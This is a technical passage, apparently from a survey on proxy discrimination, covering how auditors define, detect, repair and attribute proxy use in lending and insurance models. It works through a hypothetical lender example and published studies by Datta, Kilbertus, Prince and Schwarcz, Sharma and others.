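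Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, apply the distinction between capacity and use to EU discrimination law. They point out that a learned model could probably predict skin colour from a photograph of a face, but not every face-recognition system uses this capacity in a way that disadvantages a racial group. The distinction matters because EU law allows very few justifications for treating someone worse on grounds of a protected characteristic, but accepts a proportionate justification for indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts a group at a disadvantage.

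Tschantz doubts that anyone can turn proxy discrimination into a precise test. He finds no subset of the seven relationships that is clearly necessary and sufficient, and thinks that a precise definition will either be artificially narrow or forbid almost all classification. This objection is stronger against a general ban on proxies than against an audit that states which relationships it checks. An auditor can report the first five relationships for the lender's model without defining "proxy".

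### Proxies as effects of the protected attribute

Statistical measures show that two things go together but not why. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) start from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show what affects what. They define a proxy as anything that the protected attribute affects, directly or indirectly, and that people choose to label as a proxy. For example, diabetes affects what people buy at a pharmacy, so an auditor could label those purchases a proxy for diabetes.

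To test a model, one imagines setting the proxy to a particular value for everyone, whatever its usual causes, and then to a different value. The model shows no proxy discrimination if the distribution of its outputs stays the same. If R is the output and P is the proxy, this means that

Pr(R | do(P = p)) = Pr(R | do(P = p′)) for all values p and p′

The word "do" marks an intervention, such as moving randomly chosen people into a postcode. Looking up the people who already live there is not an intervention, since they may also differ from everyone else in age and income.

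Under this definition, deleting a feature can fail in another way. Suppose every extra unit of P raises a permitted feature X by 2, and a model's score is 3X. The model doesn't take P as an input, but an extra unit of P still raises the score by 6. To cancel the effect, the model has to include P with a weight of −6, so that the score becomes 3X − 6P. Kilbertus and his co-authors proved that leaving the proxy out is enough if it affects none of the other features. Otherwise, a lender may need the unwanted data to remove its influence.

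A *resolving variable* is one that the protected attribute affects in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. At Berkeley, women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. After adjusting for department, women's rate was slightly higher than men's. If one accepts department choice as a resolving variable, its effect on admissions is not discrimination.

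It is not always possible to tell from data whether an effect passes through a resolving variable. The computer scientists Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro constructed two situations with identical statistics, which Kilbertus and colleagues later reinterpreted in causal terms. In one, the protected attribute affects a resolving variable, which alone determines the best prediction. In the other, the best prediction uses the protected attribute directly, adding it to a different measurement, and the sum happens to equal the resolving variable. Only the second involves discrimination under Kilbertus and colleagues' definition, but no test based on the statistics alone can distinguish the two.

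The definition depends on an accurate causal graph, as Kilbertus and his co-authors acknowledge, and nobody has a reliable graph for thousands of supermarket purchases. The definition also excludes some features that most people would call proxies. Tschantz imagines an employer that wants to avoid workers with high medical costs and asks applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health leads to both willingness to gather carts and low medical costs, but the low costs do not cause the willingness. The answer is therefore a statistical proxy for medical costs, but not a causal one under this definition.

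### Features used for what they stand for

A lender might reply that its model uses B because B predicts repayment, and that B's link with diabetes is a coincidence. Prince and Schwarcz offer a way to assess this reply. They count a practice that harms a protected group as proxy discrimination only if the practice is useful at least partly because it is linked to membership of the group.

Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for better access for African Americans to tests for BRCA gene variants, which greatly raise the risk of certain cancers. Many members probably have a family history of these cancers, so membership helps the model because it reveals genetic risk. The higher price also falls mostly on African Americans, but Prince and Schwarcz would probably not call this proxy discrimination by race, because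 membership would predict claims just as well if the model took account of race. It would probably stop predicting them if the model took account of each person's genetic risk instead.

An auditor can apply the same check to the lender. Suppose that past borrowers had the same mix of diabetes and B as the 1,000 applicants, and that those with diabetes missed payments 20% of the time and the others 5%, regardless of B. Borrowers with B would then have missed payments 17% of the time and those without it 5.75%, only because most people with B have diabetes. Alternatively, B might indicate night-time purchases by people in insecure shift work, who miss payments 17% of the time whether or not they have diabetes, while everyone else misses them 5.75% of the time. The lender's records of B and missed payments would look the same in both cases, and so could the trained model. Prince and Schwarcz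 would see proxy discrimination only in the case where diabetes explains the missed payments. To tell the two cases apart, the auditor would need to know which past borrowers had diabetes.

This kind of discrimination does not require intent, because a company may know only that a feature predicts the outcome the company cares about. Prince and Schwarcz mention car insurers that set prices by credit history. Critics say credit history is a proxy for income or race, while much of the evidence suggests it measures how careful people are.

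Why a trait is predictive also affects what a company can do about proxies for it. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a car insurer that can't use gender and whose model uses part-time work as a stand-in, because women tend to drive more safely. If the insurer could measure driving directly, the stand-in would improve the model's predictions less. More data would not help in the same way with Huntington's disease. A single gene determines who will develop it, so any trace of the gene, such as a visit to a support group's website, will improve the predictions of a model that lacks the gene test.

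### Postcodes and relevant features

Postcode and race show how far these definitions differ. On the statistical view, postcode can be a proxy for race in a segregated city but not in a mixed one. A full postcode may be too detailed to pass a two-way test, but a step that groups postcodes by the majority race of their residents could pass. The causal view requires that race affect where people live, as it does where landlords discriminate, and that somebody decide to label postcode as a proxy. Prince and Schwarcz's definition depends on why the postcode is useful. Redlining qualifies because banks chose the areas by the race of their residents. Charging more for insurance in postcodes that often flood would not qualify, even if most residents belonged to one racial group, because the postcode would predict floods just as well with race held constant.

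A feature that correlates with a sensitive attribute can also be relevant to a prediction in its own right. Tschantz discusses a genetic test for the sickle haemoglobin variant, which is more common in some racial groups than in others. A purely statistical definition could classify the test as a proxy for race even when a doctor uses it to predict sickle cell anaemia, the disease the variant causes. Tschantz finds this odd, since the test has much more to do with the disease than with race. Prince and Schwarcz's definition avoids the problem because the test still predicts the disease among people of the same race. Kilbertus and his co-authors can avoid it by not labelling the test as a proxy. Datta's group would use statistics to flag the test and leave people to judge whether its use is justified, as they do when they suggest an exception for income in credit decisions.

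Which definition to use in an audit of out-of-context use depends partly on what the norm is meant to prevent. If lenders should not profit from knowing who is ill, Prince and Schwarcz's definition fits well. But under that definition the lender's model would pass when B marks shift work, even though the condition on B still lowers the approval rate of applicants with diabetes by 48 points. If illness should not keep people from getting loans, the statistical definition is safer, but it flags many features that turn out to be acceptable.

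### Proxy fishing

Tschantz warns that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and label many features as proxies even though they have little general association with the protected information. Almost any two interesting quantities have some correlation, and the auditor can choose both how to measure it and in which population. In one of his examples, a feature has no link with the protected attribute worldwide, a strong link in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. If a company sells its model worldwide but most of its customers are in Atlanta, it is unclear which population's correlation should count.

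An audit can also flag features as proxies by chance. Suppose an auditor examines 500 features in each of 20 regions, and none has any real link with diabetes. If her test gives a false alarm 1% of the time, she should expect about 100 false proxies. Testing for use as well as capacity may not shorten the list much, because some training methods give at least a little weight to every feature that correlates with the outcome.

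The lender can also fish for a population or a measure that makes B seem harmless. Fishing would be harder for both sides if they agreed on the protected information, the population, the measure and the threshold before anyone looked at the results, and then checked each suspected proxy on people whose data the auditor had not yet examined. Tschantz advises auditors to prioritize the features with the most capacity, or those that also show other relationships from his list. In the lender's case, B would come well before a feature with a strength of 0.01 that changes one decision in a thousand.

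## Finding proxy use inside a model

An auditor with white-box access can look inside the lender's model for signs that it uses B as a stand-in for diabetes, or that it builds a stand-in from several features that look harmless separately. Measuring the features one at a time cannot show either. Datta and colleagues defined proxy use in a way a computer can check, and gave algorithms that find and remove the offending steps.

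### Two thresholds

The definition treats a model as a program and splits it in two. An inner step computes a value from the inputs, and the rest of the program computes the output from that value and the inputs. The lender's model, for example, approves a loan if income is high and B is absent. One inner step is "B is absent". If U is the result of this step, the rest of the program is "approve if income is high and U is true".

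The inner step is an *(ε, δ)-proxy use* of the protected information if its proxy strength is at least ε and its influence on the output is at least δ. Proxy strength is the normalised mutual information from the previous section, which came to 0.32 for B and diabetes. Influence is the probability that the output changes when another person's result replaces the result of the inner step:

influence = Pr( rest(x, inner(x)) ≠ rest(x, inner(x′)) )

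Here x and x′ are two people drawn independently from the population. The result of the inner step comes from x′, and everything else comes from x.

In the lender's model, the swap changes the decision only if the first applicant has a high income and the two applicants differ on B. Income matters because the lender rejects everyone without a high income. The probability that the first applicant has a high income is 0.6, and the probability that the two differ on B is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, which equals B's proxy strength only by coincidence. Income is independent of B, so the influence is 0.6 × 0.32 = 0.192, and the model shows proxy use at about (0.32, 0.19).

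An auditor can calculate the same two numbers for the other steps in the rule:

| Inner step | Proxy strength for diabetes | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Income is high | 0 | 0.384 |
| B is absent | 0.32 | 0.192 |
| The whole rule | 0.06 | 0.499 |

Income has twice as much influence as B but no association with diabetes. With both thresholds at 0.1, the auditor would flag only the condition on B.

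Measuring influence reveals proxy use that is not visible in a model's outputs. The retailer that masked its targeting of pregnant customers with decoy advertisements produced outputs with no overall link to pregnancy, but its check for vitamins and lotion still has a proxy strength of 1 and an influence of 0.32. Influence does not measure harm, because it counts changes in either direction. Half of the changes behind the figure of 0.192 turn an approval into a rejection and half do the opposite, so the figure does not show that applicants with diabetes are disadvantaged.

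### Why the program's text matters

It would be simpler to define proxy use by a model's behaviour alone, meaning which output it gives for each input. Two programs with the same behaviour would then always get the same verdict. Datta and colleagues proved that no such definition can have all four of these properties:

- *Explicit use*: if the protected information is an input, and changing it can change the output, the model has proxy use.
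- *Preprocessing*: suppose a model has proxy use and one of its inputs follows exactly from the others. A version that calculates this input, instead of receiving it, also has proxy use.
- *Dummy*: adding or removing an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
- *Independence*: if the inputs are independent of the protected information, the model has no proxy use.

The proof needs only three yes-or-no facts. Suppose half of all applicants have an illness, and a clerk tosses a coin for each applicant. The clerk then writes a code in the file, which is 1 if the applicant is ill or the coin landed heads, but not both, and 0 otherwise. Any two of these facts are independent, but together they determine the third. A model receives the code and whether the applicant is ill, and approves the loan if the code is 1 or the applicant is ill, but not both.

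1. The illness is an input and can change the output, so the model has proxy use by the first property.
2. Give the model the coin toss as an extra input that it ignores. By the dummy property, it still has proxy use.
3. Now let the model calculate the code from the coin and the illness instead of reading it from the file. By the preprocessing property, it still has proxy use.
4. The model now combines the coin with the illness, and then combines the result with the illness again. The second operation undoes the first, so the model simply approves everyone whose coin landed heads. The illness no longer has any effect, and by the dummy property one can remove it without changing the verdict.
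5. The only input left is the coin, which is independent of the illness. By the independence property the model has no proxy use, which contradicts step 4.

The problem comes from treating a program that mentions the illness twice as the same as one that never mentions it. A definition based on the program's text can distinguish them, because an auditor can replace one mention of the illness in the longer program, leave the other alone and see the output change. Datta and his co-authors therefore apply their definition to the steps written in the program, and it satisfies text-based versions of the four properties.

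This choice also lets the auditor point to a particular step and ask people whether it is appropriate. But it means that two programs that treat every applicant identically can get different verdicts. Sometimes this produces a false alarm, as with the longer coin program, where nobody's loan depends on illness.

It can also hide real proxy use. Suppose two products reveal pregnancy only in combination, as two features did for diabetes earlier. Pregnant customers buy exactly one of them, and everyone else buys both or neither. The masking retailer could write a program that checks whether a customer bought exactly one, and that check would be a perfect proxy. Or it could write a decision tree that checks for the first product, then the second, and then whether the customer looks at advertisements. If half of the pregnant customers and half of the others look at advertisements, neither the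 whole tree nor any step in it is associated with pregnancy. The auditor would find a proxy strength of zero everywhere, although the tree treats each customer exactly as the first program did.

In a companion paper, *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues acknowledge that an "intentional adversary" can subvert their way of splitting programs. This may also happen without bad intent, since training software often builds trees that test one feature at a time. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) proves a related result in formal logic. If background knowledge links a proxy to a protected attribute, someone can construct two decision procedures that are equivalent given that knowledge, one of which is biased under the paper's definition.

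### Searching for proxies

The detection algorithm works on programs made of numbers, features, arithmetic, comparisons and if-then-else rules. This covers decision trees, linear models and random forests, which combine the outputs of many trees. The algorithm goes through the program as follows:

1. It lists every sub-expression, from single conditions up to the whole program. If the same sub-expression occurs in several places, it considers each combination of places.
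2. It computes the result of each sub-expression for everyone in a dataset that also records the protected information, and calculates the proxy strength.
3. If the strength reaches ε, it calculates the influence by swapping results between people.
4. It reports every sub-expression that reaches both thresholds.

The auditor doesn't have to suspect B in advance, because the algorithm tests every step. Datta and colleagues proved that it finds every proxy use that fits their definition. According to the companion paper, however, the definition does not cover every kind of indirect discrimination. To guard against chance associations, the algorithm can search one part of the data and check each reported proxy on another.

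Calculating influence exactly means comparing each person with every other, which would take about 2.3 billion comparisons for 48,000 people. But by a standard statistical bound, about 18,400 random pairs are enough to estimate influence to within 0.01 with 95% confidence.

The number of sub-expressions is harder to deal with. In a decision tree, it grows in proportion to the tree's size. But a linear model adds up many terms, and because the order of addition doesn't matter, any subset of them could be the proxy. A model with 30 terms has more than a billion subsets.

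### Repairing a model

After the search, people decide which of the reported steps are inappropriate. The repair algorithm tries replacing each of these steps, or a smaller step inside or next to it, with a constant. For each candidate, it picks the constant that keeps the model most accurate and checks whether the proxy's strength or influence has fallen below its threshold. It keeps the most accurate version that passes, then searches again. This repeats until no inappropriate proxy use remains. The process always ends, because replacing the whole inappropriate step with a constant always passes the check and every replacement makes the program smaller.

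In the lender's model, the algorithm could replace "B is absent" with "true" or "false". Using "true" would leave a model that depends on income alone, which would change the decision for the 120 applicants who have both B and a high income. Using "false" would reject everyone, including the 480 people the old model approved. If accuracy means agreement with the old model, the algorithm picks "true". It does not retrain the model, so the model cannot learn a new proxy to replace the old one.

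A repaired model can still contain a proxy if the proxy's influence is below a set threshold. In one experiment, Datta and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict income for loan decisions and searched it for proxies for gender. The tree's first condition tested the applicant's family relationship, which usually reveals gender because its values include "husband" and "wife". The repair algorithm left this condition in place and replaced a deeper condition about education, which reduced the first condition's influence to below the threshold.

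In *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), Sharma, who works for the lender Upstart, proposes adjusting a revealing feature instead of removing it. A second model uses the other features to calculate a correction that makes the feature less revealing while changing it as little as possible. In California census data, low education was a proxy for the racial category "some other race". After adjustment with a small neural network, education revealed less about race at each of three settings and kept 51% to 89% of its contribution to accuracy. The method adjusts single features, so it does not stop a model from combining several of them into a proxy.

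### Experiments on small models

Datta and colleagues tested their algorithms on simulated business problems. In the main one, a financial company wants to find customers with high incomes without relying on their marital status. The researchers trained a decision tree on the UCI Adult dataset, which contains about 48,000 US census records, with marital status removed. The tree still used relationship status, which was essentially a more detailed version of marital status.

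They removed that feature too and trained the model again. Its predictions now had little association with marital status, but the search found a new proxy that combined three conditions: an age of at most 31, a particular sex, and capital losses of at most $1,882.50. This combination reached 0.1 on both proxy strength and influence. It was a much weaker proxy than B, but few people would think to check these three features together. Deleting all three might have made the model less accurate. The repair algorithm instead removed the proxy and left most of the tree unchanged.

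In the other cases, the researchers looked more closely at the reported step to find out which part of it mattered:

- **Contraception advertising.** A model trained on a 1987 survey of Indonesian women predicted who used contraception, with religion as the protected information. The search flagged a step that picked out women under 31 with below-average education and fewer than four children. Low education alone turned out to have a stronger association with religion and nearly as much influence. The researchers considered this potentially concerning.
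- **Student assistance.** The model that used study time as a proxy for drinking came from about 700 records of Portuguese school students. The reported step combined little study time with a father's below-average education. Study time alone had more influence than the whole step and almost as much association with drinking. The researchers would have been more worried if the father's education had been the proxy.
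- **Credit advertising.** Here the concern was health. A model that identified people with student loans contained a step that gave worse results to families with more children, which the researchers thought might be inappropriate. A model that identified people with credit cards used an income of at most $33,315 as a proxy, which they thought justifiable.

These cases show that people can judge the search's output when models are small and features have meaningful names. The researchers made the judgements themselves, so it's unclear from these cases whether different people would agree.

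Datta and his co-authors also planted proxies. They trained one tree to predict students' grades and another to predict their drinking, and inserted the second at random positions in the first. The algorithm found the planted tree every time. This was not a hard test, because their theorem already guaranteed the result and each planted proxy was a single intact step. The experiment was more informative about how much repair changes a model's predictions. The share of students who got the same prediction from the repaired and original models fell roughly in proportion to the planted proxy's influence. Removing a minor proxy therefore changed few predictions. Occasionally it changed none, because the training software had left some unnecessary steps in the tree.

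### Proxies that reveal only a few people

A proxy can be a serious problem even when its measured strength is low. Datta and colleagues analysed the promotion exams in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a US Supreme Court case about 118 firefighters in New Haven. The city had decided not to promote anyone because too few minority candidates qualified. In the data, a qualifying result for lieutenant perfectly predicted that a candidate was not from a minority, but a failing result did not predict that the candidate was from one. As a result, the steps that selected lieutenants and captains had proxy strengths of only 0.051 and 0.060, compared with 0.044 for the whole rule. An auditor who set ε at 0.1, as in the census experiment, would have missed both steps.

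Sharma offers a test designed for such cases. Instead of averaging over everyone, it looks for the values of a feature at which the share of people with the protected trait is highest. The feature counts as a proxy if this share reaches

T = Kπ / (1 − π + Kπ)

where π is the share of the whole population with the trait. K is the strength of evidence that the auditor requires, meaning how many times more common the values must be among people with the trait than among others. Using the same K for every group matters because a fixed cutoff would be far harder to reach for a rare trait than for a common one.

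At K = 19, which Sharma uses as an illustration, the threshold for diabetes in the lender example is 82.6%. Everyone who bought insulin needles has diabetes, so that feature exceeds the threshold, although its proxy strength is only 0.03. With only ten buyers, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval would be about 69%, so an auditor would want more data. Only 80% of the applicants with B have diabetes, so B falls below the threshold, even though it affects many more people. The two measures detect different problems, and an auditor could reasonably use both.

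Sharma's simulations show that mutual information, which is an average, can understate a strong link that affects few people. One feature had a value that occurred in 1% of people, about 92% of whom belonged to the protected group. Its mutual information with group membership was 0.014, compared with 0.315 for a feature whose peak link with the group was about as strong but which affected many more people. Sharma's test examines features rather than steps inside a model, so it measures a feature's capacity to act as a proxy, not whether a model uses it as one. An auditor could apply the same formula to the steps inside a model and combine it with a measure of their influence.

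### Missing data on the protected information

Both kinds of test need data on who has the protected trait. US lenders rarely know their applicants' race, so they often estimate it from surnames and addresses. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that these estimates can hide real disparities or create false ones, depending on whom they misclassify. It recommends treating the resulting audits as diagnostic rather than definitive.

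Even well-calibrated estimates pull the measured share of a group towards the population average, so a real proxy can seem to fall below the threshold. Sharma proposes lowering the threshold to compensate. This helps with random noise, but may not help if the errors follow patterns of geography or income that also affect the model's decisions.

An auditor who infers diabetes from pharmacy purchases risks a circular result, because the lender's model uses the same purchases. If she assumes that everyone with B has diabetes and nobody else does, she will find that B is a perfect proxy, with a strength of 1, when its true strength is 0.32. To avoid this, she needs at least a sample of applicants whose health she knows from another source.

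The sample also has to resemble the people the system is used to judge. Datta and colleagues point out that real associations missing from the data are harder to correct for than false ones. People can dismiss a step that the algorithm reports because of a false association, but when a real association is missing, the algorithm reports nothing for them to review.

### Many weak proxies acting together

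A model might contain dozens of steps that each have little influence but have a lot together. Datta and colleagues test one sub-expression at a time, so they can miss such a group unless its steps form a larger sub-expression. They can recognise a sum of several terms in a linear model, but only by searching an enormous number of sums.

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, solved much of this problem for linear regression, where the output is a weighted sum of the features. They let an inner step include any fraction, from 0 to 1, of each term. Fractions matter because terms can partly cancel. Suppose one term equals Z + N and another equals −2N, where Z is the protected information and N is unrelated noise. The first term plus half of the second equals Z, but neither term alone nor their full sum, Z − N, is a perfect proxy.

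In this version, a proxy's strength is its squared correlation with the protected information, and its influence is its variance divided by the variance of the model's output. Yeom and colleagues represent every possible inner step as an arrow. Arrows that point closer to the direction of the protected information are more strongly correlated with it, and longer arrows have more influence. Finding proxies then means looking for the longest arrow within a certain angle of the protected information. Standard optimisation methods can solve an approximate version of this problem without listing the combinations, and took under a second in Yeom and colleagues' experiments. The approximate version never misses a proxy, but it can raise false alarms.

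They first studied a list that Chicago police used to score people's risk of involvement in a shooting. They did not have the model behind the scores, so they trained a linear model that explained about 80% of the variation in them. They found only weak proxies for race and gender. Much of the proxy use for race came from gang membership, which they thought could plausibly be exempted.

The second model predicted violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities from 90 features, and its proxies for race were strong. A combination of 58 features had a squared correlation of at least 0.85 with a community's racial composition, compared with 0.73 for the best single feature. The combination's influence was 0.34. Exempting any one feature made little difference, because related features could form a proxy that was nearly as strong.

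Another combination in the crime model had an influence of 14.5, meaning it varied 14.5 times as much as the model's output, because the other terms cancelled most of its variation. Researchers disagree about whether a cancelled step should count as use. In the earlier example, a score of 3X − 6P stays the same when a proxy P changes, because P also raises X. Changing P while holding X fixed does change the score, so P has influence. Tschantz points out that Kilbertus and his co-authors instead look at the total effect, which lets X respond to P, so in their view the cancellation removes the discrimination.

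The disagreement matters when an auditor repairs the model. The term −6P is influential and could count as proxy use, but replacing it with a constant would bring back the effect it cancels, at least until the algorithm also flagged 3X. An auditor with reliable causal information should therefore check the total effect before repairing anything.

Other tests consider all the features together instead of looking for a particular step. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes predicting the protected attribute from all the variables an insurer uses. Accurate predictions show that the variables can jointly stand in for the attribute, which makes proxy discrimination possible, but they don't measure how much of it a given pricing model contains. Under a draft Colorado regulation, an insurer would instead compare two regression models, and a variable would be suspect if its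 coefficient changed between them. The Federal Trade Commission applied the same logic in 2007 to examine whether credit-based insurance scores were proxies for race or neighbourhood income.

*Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* proposes that courts compare the total proxy power of alternative algorithms and prefer the one with the least. This would count many weak proxies together and would not always require a fixed threshold. But someone has to build an alternative, and the lender can't tell from a total which step to change.

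### Neural networks

None of these search methods works on a large neural network. Datta and colleagues note that their programming language can express one, but the program would be prohibitively long. A single unit that adds 1,000 inputs contains about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sums. The shortcut for linear regression doesn't apply either, because a network's output is not a weighted sum of its inputs. Even if a search found a proxy, it might be a mixture of thousands of internal numbers, which people would struggle to judge, unlike a proxy such as "studies very little". Researchers have therefore turned to other methods, such as training probes on a network's internal states.

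For language models, Sharma suggests checking the input instead. A classifier would estimate from a user's text whether the user belongs to a protected group, and a second program would rewrite text that revealed this, for example by changing a dialect into standard English. Sharma has not tested the idea, and warns that researchers have not extensively checked whether such rewriting preserves meaning. The rewriting could reduce what a language model can infer about the user, but an auditor would still not know which inferences affect the model's output.

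## Measuring how much a feature mattered

An auditor who can run a model but not inspect its internals can measure how much each input mattered. Suppose the lender rejects an applicant who has a high income and whose pharmacy purchases show pattern B. She suspects that her shopping counted against her. *Attribution* methods can test this by dividing credit for the model's output among its inputs. If B gets most of the credit for the rejection, the auditor has evidence that a feature from the wrong context drove the decision.

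### Changing one input

Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, measure an input's influence by breaking its link with all the other inputs. The auditor first picks a quantity of interest, Q, such as the approval rate for some group. She then gives everyone a random person's value of input *i*, as in the test of an inner step, and runs the model again:

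influence of *i* on Q = Q(original inputs) − Q(inputs with *i* replaced at random)

In one example, a moving company's hiring model receives both gender and weight-lifting ability, and accepts 20% of women. Replacing the women's gender with random values doesn't change this figure, but replacing their lifting ability raises it, so the model must be relying on lifting ability. A correlation between gender and hiring could not have shown this, because men can lift more on average and the correlation would appear whichever feature the model used. The difference matters legally because the company may be able to defend a test of strength as necessary for the job.

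In the lender example, let Q be the approval rate for applicants with diabetes, which is 12%. If B were replaced at random, 80% of these applicants would lack it and 60% of those would have a high income, so the model would approve 48%. The influence of B on their approval rate is 12 − 48 = −36 percentage points. The earlier figure was 48 points because it came from removing the condition on B altogether, whereas a random B still blocks a fifth of applicants. Q can also be the gap between the two groups' approval rates. Randomising B removes the whole 45-point gap, while randomising income leaves it unchanged, so B accounts for the disparity.

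Datta, Sen and Zick tested the measure on models that used census data to predict income and models that used a survey of young Americans to predict arrests. They trained four kinds of model on each dataset, once with gender as an input and once without. Removing gender changed the correlation between gender and the output by at most 0.013, and in two of the eight cases the correlation rose. The influence of gender ranged from 0.012 to 0.149 when it was an input, and fell to exactly 0 in every case when it was removed.

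That zero influence is correct but easy to misread, because a model may reconstruct gender from other features through redundant encoding. An auditor who found that diabetes had no influence on the lender's model would know only that the model doesn't use a diagnosis directly.

### Sharing credit among several inputs

Changing one input at a time can miss features that matter together. If an applicant has a low income and shows B, changing either feature alone still leaves her rejected, so neither seems to have any influence. Among 19,537 people in the census data, more than half had no single feature that could change their result.

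Datta, Sen and Zick therefore also change sets of inputs and combine the results using the *Shapley value*. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised it to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members, and political scientists use it to measure voting power. To apply it to a model, one reveals an applicant's features one after another in a random order. Each time, one records how much the average output changes, with the features not yet revealed still varying as they do in the population. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it makes over all possible orders. In symbols,

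φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here N is the set of all n features, S is the set revealed before feature *i*, and v(S) is the average output once S is known. The fraction with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*.

One argument for the formula is that it is the only one that satisfies four conditions: features that always make the same difference get equal credit, a feature that never makes a difference gets none, the credits add up to the total effect, and the credits for the sum of two models are the sums of the credits for each. Datta, Sen and Zick find the last condition hard to justify for influence. They rely instead on a theorem that replaces the second and fourth conditions with a more natural one, that a feature should not lose credit if its contributions rise in every setting. SHAP, which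 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, made Shapley values the most widely used way to explain a model's predictions.

An approval counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, and the average over all applicants is 0.48. The applicant has high income and B. The average is 0.80 among applicants who share her high income, because 80% of applicants lack B, and 0 among applicants who have B, whatever their income.

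| Order | Change from income | Change from B |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then B | 0.80 − 0.48 = +0.32 | 0 − 0.80 = −0.80 |
| B, then income | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0.48 = −0.48 |
| Average | **+0.16** | **−0.64** |

The two values add up to −0.48, the difference between her result and the average. Income raised her result, and B lowered it by more than 0.48.

Reports like this can correct a person's guess about the reason for a decision. Datta, Sen and Zick describe a 23-year-old man from Vietnam with capital gains of $14,344, whom their model classed as having a low income. Only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 had low incomes, so he might have suspected that the reason was his ethnicity or country of origin, but the features that counted most against him were marital status, family relationship and education. Another man had no history of drug use or smoking, but a model predicted that he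 had been arrested. His race, age and gender contributed most to that prediction.

### Features that go together

Suppose the lender's files also contain a feature C that always equals B, perhaps because the pharmacy records the same purchases under a second code. The model never reads C. C's credit depends on how one fills in the features that are still unknown when calculating v(S). Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, give the two usual formulas:

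- **Interventional:** v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]. The unknown features come from a random person, regardless of the known ones.
- **Conditional:** v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]. The unknown features come from people who share the known ones.

In the interventional version, C gets 0 because the model doesn't use it, and the other values stay as they were. In the conditional version, learning C also reveals B, so whichever of the two comes first gets their whole contribution and the other gets 0. There are six possible orders. B comes first in two of them and gets −0.48 each time. In another, B comes after income but before C and gets −0.80. In the remaining three it gets 0, so its average is (−0.48 − 0.48 − 0.80)/6 = −0.29. C gets the same average by symmetry. Income gets +0.32 in the two orders where it comes first and 0 in the rest, for an average of +0.11.

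| Feature | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.16 | +0.11 |
| B | −0.64 | −0.29 |
| C, which the model never reads | 0 | −0.29 |

The interventional version measures which inputs the model responds to. The conditional version measures how much each fact about the applicant helps predict the decision. C predicts the decision as well as B does, even though changing C in the lender's file would not change it.

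The conditional version can give credit to protected information that the model never receives. This may appeal to an auditor looking for out-of-context use, but the credit shows only an association with the decision, which the approval rates already showed. If C were a diagnosis in the lender's files and this applicant had diabetes, the diagnosis would get −0.22. But it would also get some credit under a model that used only income, as long as people with diabetes earned less than others. To establish out-of-context use, the auditor needs the interventional version to find which features the model uses, and then a separate measure, such as proxy strength, to find what those features stand for.

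Both steps are necessary because an influential feature may reveal nothing about the person. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) points out that both versions of SHAP give credit to *suppressor variables*, which have no statistical link to the outcome a model predicts but help the model interpret other features. For example, if many people buy the products behind B as gifts in December, a model might give B less weight then. The month would get credit for some decisions, although it is unrelated to whether someone has diabetes.

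The interventional version also has a weakness because it runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as B present and C absent. People often average the size of a feature's SHAP values over many cases and discard the feature if the average is small. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a function that depends on two features, one of which has a SHAP value of exactly 0 at every point in the data. They also proved that a feature is irrelevant if its SHAP values are zero for all combinations of the values that the features take separately. An auditor can approximate this test by shuffling each column of the data independently before calculating the SHAP values, but this may also reveal a dependence that affects only combinations no real applicant has.

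Correlated features cause another problem when a lender retrains its model. If B and C are equally useful, one training run may produce a model that uses B and the next a model that uses C, although both models approve the same people. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be accurate for each model, stay the same after retraining and rank every feature. If two good models rank B and C in opposite orders, any single ranking is wrong about one of them. They examined 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. In their credit example, income and the ratio of debt to income can each rank first in about half of 20 retrainings, so the reason a lender gives a rejected applicant may depend on a random number used in training.

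Caraker and colleagues accept that SHAP computes the right values for each individual model, but they recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 models and reporting ties. This suits an auditor who is judging a training procedure. But a single model made the decision about the applicant, and an average over models that might have replaced it can't show whether it used B.

Treating related features as one group avoids much of the trouble. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that crediting features one at a time can fail even for very simple functions when some features are correlated, and gives a positive result for crediting groups. In the lender's case, if B and C form one group, both versions of the Shapley value give the group −0.64 and income +0.16. But the auditor first has to decide which features belong together, which may be hard with thousands of purchases.

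### Influence through other features

Interventional attribution gives a diagnosis no credit if the model doesn't read it. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, offer a way to measure how much a feature affects a model through its proxies. Their idea is to change the other features just enough that nobody can predict the protected information from them, and then run the same model on the altered data. The indirect influence is the resulting loss of accuracy:

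indirect influence of *i* = accuracy on the original data − accuracy on the data with *i* obscured

Obscuring diabetes in a numerical feature such as pharmacy spending starts with ranking applicants by spending, separately for those with and without diabetes. People at the same relative position in the two groups then get the same new amount, halfway between their old ones. Spending now has the same distribution in both groups, so it no longer helps predict diabetes, but each group keeps its original order.

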